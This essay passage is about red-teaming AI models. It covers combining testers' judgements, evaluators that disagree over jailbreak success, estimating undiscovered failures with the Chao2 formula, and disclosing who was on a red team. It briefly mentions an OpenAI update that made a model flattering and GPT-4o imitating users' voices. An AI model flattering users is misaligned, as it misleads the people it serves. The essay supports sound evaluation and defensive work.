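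Voting has a good record in medicine, where everyone who votes can usually read the evidence. *Making better decisions in groups* describes studies in which the majority opinion of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the best individual's, but warns that the result depends on how reliable each opinion is. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* tested a more flexible rule on mammograms, which recalls a patient if at least a chosen share of radiologists would do so. This rule can catch more cancers and raise fewer false alarms only if that share lies between the average radiologist's true-alarm and false-alarm rates. These two rates are equal for the Telugu reader's colleagues, so no such share exists.

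The last row of the table is the most useful for a company. I assumed that the second Telugu reader accepts 80% of real failures and 10% of mistaken reports, which is no better than an ordinary colleague does with an obvious failure. Even so, this one reader does much better than a majority of five on the Telugu failure. A company that receives a report from its only expert should therefore look for another person with the same knowledge before it considers voting rules.

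### What discussion improves

The figures for discussion depend heavily on how persuasive the Telugu reader is. If she convinced only 30% of her colleagues instead of 60%, the group would miss 65% of failures like the one she found.

The expert panels on AI risk used the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol to organise their discussions. In both, people revise their first answers after seeing the group's. IDEA adds a discussion, led by a facilitator, where participants question each other's evidence. The revised answers are private and nobody has to agree, which reduces the pressure to conform.

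*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a Great Barrier Reef study that measured how the second round affected accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 stayed for both rounds. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also became more accurate. Participants aimed for ranges that would contain the right answer 80% of the time, and the typical group's ranges did so 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

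The gains were small for groups, and only about half of the changes to a group's average brought it closer to the truth. The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Some came from clearing up misunderstandings, as when one participant cut an estimate from 60 to 0.6 during the discussion. Discussion might also help red teamers who define "severe" differently.

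Participants were reluctant to change their minds, typically revising only three of their 13 best guesses. This reluctance protects a group from being swayed by one confident speaker, but it could also prevent the Telugu reader from convincing anyone.

The reef study was about estimating quantities, but a group reviewing a report has to decide whether a claim is true. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* provides somewhat closer evidence. It reports that the IDEA protocol has helped experts predict which research findings other scientists can replicate.

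Discussion works much less well for drawing up the initial list of failures. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that members of 31 teams had found alone in a software requirements document with those their teams reported after meeting. The pooled individual lists were significantly better for every class of defect. Meetings found some new defects, especially when teams put more effort into them, but on average they lost more defects than they gained. A red team should therefore collect everyone's reports before it meets and not let the meeting delete any of them.

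### Keep first, rank later

This suggests splitting the work into two stages. The company would first keep every finding that it can reproduce and that a qualified person considers a failure. It would combine and weight people's judgements only afterwards, when deciding which failures to deal with first.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used a similar division to identify emerging issues in biotechnology. Participants investigated and submitted issues, scored the collected issues privately and anonymously, then discussed them and scored them again. An issue that only one person had thought of could therefore reach the discussion, where that person could explain why it mattered.

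One objection is the cost of checking every report. If a team files 1,000 reports and each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 167 hours, or nearly $17,000 at $100 an hour. That seems affordable for a developer of a leading model. The organisers of a contest with tens of thousands of successful attacks could not afford to check them all, and would first have to group near-copies and read a few from each group.

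A more serious objection is that ranking can have the same effect as deleting. A company that has time to fix only the top 50 failures has in practice rejected the rest. Suppose the Telugu reader rates the severity of her find 8 out of 10 and nine colleagues rate it 1. The average is 1.7. If discussion persuades two of the nine to say 8 as well, the average rises only to 3.1, and the report could still end up near the bottom of the list. The reef participants changed their answers at roughly that rate.

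I think the split is still the better system, but only if the company ranks each failure by the ratings of people who can judge it. If a second Telugu reader gives the phrase a 7, the report should enter the ranking at 7.5, whatever the other eight raters think. The company could also set aside some time for reports with one very high rating and many low ones, since the person who gave the high rating may be mistaken or may be the only one who understands the problem.

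Severity ratings also combine several questions. A tester who rates a failure 8 may mean that it will affect many people, will hurt a few people badly, or breaks an important rule. The company would do better to ask these questions separately. Performance weights suit the first question, which is factual, but not the question of how much the phrase demeans people, which is partly about values. A written explanation from each side, like those STAR's arbitrators read, would help the company see which question people disagree about.

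The studies of status suggest that reputation is a poor way to choose the raters, and the reef study gives this some support. Its participants recommended 85 men and only 37 women as experts, yet the typical woman's ranges contained the right answer 81% of the time, close to the 80% target, compared with 61% for the typical man. The women's ranges were slightly wider, and the 20-point gap could be partly due to chance because the researchers compared many traits.

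### Who decides what counts as a failure

Even when every tester accepts a report, the developer still judges it against its own policies. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a red-teaming exercise, OpenAI staff determine which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. OpenAI's usage policies and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, help guide these decisions.

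Reports need some sort of filter because testers can object to things a model ought to do, such as giving a doctor frank answers about overdoses. Reviewing reports can also lead to new rules and safeguards. When testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated a user's voice, OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices and built tests to detect when it used others.

But the people who wrote the existing policies had their own blind spots, and new kinds of failure are the least likely to be covered. A rule against demeaning people by caste would quickly settle the case of the Telugu phrase. If the policy mentions only race, religion and gender, somebody has to argue for a change, and the tester may not be there to do it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They don't report how often OpenAI rejects a finding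 or whether it tells the tester why.

Having a policy against a behavior isn't enough either. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but the company had no test for it and no rule that a tester's unease could delay a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such unease, even when its measurements look good.

Large exercises often use software to decide whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models to one kind of attack. The reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. A human reader counted 48 successes, or 4.6%.

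All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the replies, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed. If a company had kept only the replies that all eight flagged, it would have kept ten and found at most nine of the successes. If it had asked people to read every reply that any evaluator flagged, they would have read 122 and seen at least 45 of the successes. For this set of replies, the second rule was clearly better, and it still saved almost nine-tenths of the reading.

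OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the successes, 23 of them because they involved misinformation, a category it doesn't have. It also flagged 45 replies that the human reader didn't count as successes, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another evaluator rated harm on a five-point scale, giving a success rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

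Researchers often adopt such standards without discussing them. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Eighteen left the definition to the model that did the judging.

One person, the paper's first author, set the human standard in this study, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this. Someone who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Other readers might have found more or fewer than 48 successes. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because people will need more knowledge to judge the outputs of more capable models. A company that recruits testers from 29 countries and then has five people in San Francisco grade the results may therefore lose much of the benefit of recruiting so widely.

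### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between testers' reports also gives some indication of how many failures the team missed. If nearly every failure was found by several testers, there are probably few left that these testers could find. If most were found by only one tester, there are probably many more.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have failed to see. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain a formula known as Chao2. Let $T$ be the number of testers, $f_1$ the number of failures that exactly one tester found, and $f_2$ the number that exactly two found. The estimated number of failures that nobody found is at least

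$$\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

With many testers the first fraction is close to 1, which leaves $f_1^2/(2f_2)$.

Suppose 50 testers find 40 different failures, of which 20 were found by only one tester and 10 by exactly two. The formula gives 20²/(2 × 10), or about 20 more failures not yet found. The total is therefore probably at least 60, which means the team has found at most about two-thirds of them.

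The reasoning behind the formula has three steps:

1. Estimate how many new failures one more tester would find. On average, each of the 50 testers found 20/50, or 0.4, failures that nobody else did. The next tester should add about the same number.
2. Estimate how hard the rarely found failures are to find. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes gives the average chance that a tester finds one of the failures that only one person found. It is about $2f_2/((T-1)f_1)$, or 2% here.
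3. Divide the first number by the second. If each missing failure had a 2% chance of being found by the next tester, there would have to be about 20 of them to produce 0.4 new finds.

The result is a lower bound because the failures everybody missed are probably harder to find than those one person found. If the true chance is only 1%, about 40 remain.

The estimate is also imprecise. In this example, Chao and Colwell's formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of about 7 to 58 missing failures. According to another of their formulas, the company would need about 60 more testers of the same kind to find 90% of the estimated total, and about 280 more to find practically all of it.

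Software engineers have used this family of methods since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. The methods are sensitive to mistakes about which finds are the same. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that researchers never see again, which makes a population look larger than it is. Duplicate reports can do the same in red teaming. Suppose two testers each found ten of the failures, but staff don't notice that the reports match for five of them and list each of those five twice. Then $f_1$ rises to 30, $f_2$ falls to 5, and the estimate rises from 20 to about 90. Mistaken reports have a similar effect, because usually only one person makes each mistake. Staff should therefore check the reports before applying the formula.

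Majority rule causes the opposite error. If the company discards everything that only one tester found, it loses half of its 40 finds. It also loses the evidence that more remain, because $f_1$ becomes zero and so does the estimate.

### When the estimate falls to zero

The formula's greatest weakness is that it can't account for failures that none of the testers are able to find. Suppose a model has 60 failures that appear only in English and 15 that appear only in Farsi. Fifty testers, none of whom speaks Farsi, each have a 20% chance of finding any given English failure. At least two testers will almost certainly find each of the 60 English failures. The formula then gives an estimate of zero remaining failures, although all 15 Farsi failures remain.

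Zero is still a correct lower bound in this case, but a useless one. Adding testers of the same kind would only make the company more confident that it had finished.

If the team added one Farsi speaker and she found five of the 15 failures, $f_1$ would become 5 and $f_2$ would remain zero. When $f_2$ is zero, Chao and Colwell use $f_1(f_1-1)/2$ in place of $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, which gives an estimate of about ten more failures. That matches the ten she missed, but only by luck, since three finds would have given an estimate of three and eight finds an estimate of 27. The exact estimate matters less than its rise from zero to clearly above zero, which gives the company a reason to hire more Farsi speakers.

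The formula also assumes that the testers are independent and chosen at random. Real testers share tips, which increases the number of failures that two people find and makes the estimate too low. A company should therefore make a separate estimate for each language or subject, and treat any area with only one tester or none as unknown.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, instead estimate the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Their method gives an upper limit on this chance, and a developer can check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough. In an experiment on real coding-agent sessions, bringing the limit below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. With a cheap automatic judge and occasional human checks, the method needed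 nearly 9,000 sessions but only about 900 human judgements.

This guarantee requires test cases drawn from the same mix of tasks users will bring, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way. Red teamers choose what to try, so their attacks don't meet this requirement, but test cases from a trial with randomly chosen users might. Every real failure must also have some chance of reaching a judge who labels it correctly, so this method, like red teaming, requires people who read Farsi.

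Even a valid limit can hide a small group's problems. If 0.5% of conversations are in Farsi, new failures in all of them would add only half a percentage point to the total. A developer that stopped testing at a limit of 10%, or even 1%, might never have looked at Farsi. To avoid this, it would have to set a separate limit for each language it cared about.

A red team that finds nothing raises the same difficulty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should reassure a developer. Suppose each attempt would succeed with probability $q_1$ against a risky model and $q_0$ against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent attempts without a success, the odds that the model is risky should be multiplied by

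$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. If a team instead runs 520 fixed prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding against a risky model and a 1 in 2,000 chance against an acceptable one, and all of them fail, the odds are multiplied by only 0.77. A team that can't recognise a model's failures in Farsi has no chance of reporting them, whether the model is risky or acceptable, so the odds stay the same however long the team works.

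Kaur also argues that clean results can be useful evidence. If a risky model would show the harm in 1% of replies, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. Red teams are therefore most informative about frequent failures in areas their members understand.

### What outsiders would need to know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean those risks are low. It also says the team's composition and instructions can significantly influence the results, including which risks the team covers. An outsider who reads that a model passed red-teaming therefore needs to know who was on the red team.

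There is no standard for disclosing this. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers, several of which concern composition:

- What were the criteria for including or excluding members, and why?
- How diverse is the team in relevant demographic characteristics?
- How many members came from inside the company and how many from outside?
- How is expertise in different subjects distributed among them?
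- What biases or blind spots might the team have?
- What incentives did members have to contribute?

They also ask about time limits, instructions, access to the model, and who can read the final reports. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose testers' backgrounds and areas of focus, the model versions they tested, and examples that influenced decisions.

Answers to these questions would be a great improvement on a headcount, but they wouldn't be enough to judge coverage. Outsiders also need to know what people with each kind of knowledge tested and what happened to their reports. A short table could tell them, as in this invented example:

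| Area | Testers able to judge replies | Hours | Failures reported | Accepted | Found by one tester / by two | Who reviewed the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice in English | 12 | 240 | 40 | 32 | 8 / 8 | Two doctors |
| All subjects in Farsi | 2 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 / 0 | Staff using translation |
| All subjects in Telugu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | Nobody |

The medical testing was fairly thorough, with an estimated total of about four failures that these testers could find but hadn't yet. Staff who couldn't read Farsi rejected three-quarters of the Farsi reports, and mistakes by these reviewers are at least as likely an explanation as careless testing. The two Farsi speakers had no accepted failures in common, which suggests that more remain, but three accepted failures are too few for a useful estimate. The Telugu counts are zero because nobody tested in Telugu.

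The number of rejected reports is probably the figure companies would least like to publish, but it is also one of the most useful, especially alongside the reasons for rejection. If most of the rejected reports were outside existing policy, outsiders could ask whether the policy should change. If most were rejected because staff couldn't reproduce the problem, the explanation may be chance or too few attempts.

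If a team has only two Farsi speakers, colleagues could easily use such a table to work out who filed which reports. A tester also may not want the public to know about a disability or sexual orientation that qualified her for the work. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing details of an attack can help people misuse a model. The company could merge small groups in the public version and show the complete table to an outside reviewer. Neither version would need to include the wording of attacks, because outsiders can judge coverage from the areas, the testers' knowledge and the counts.
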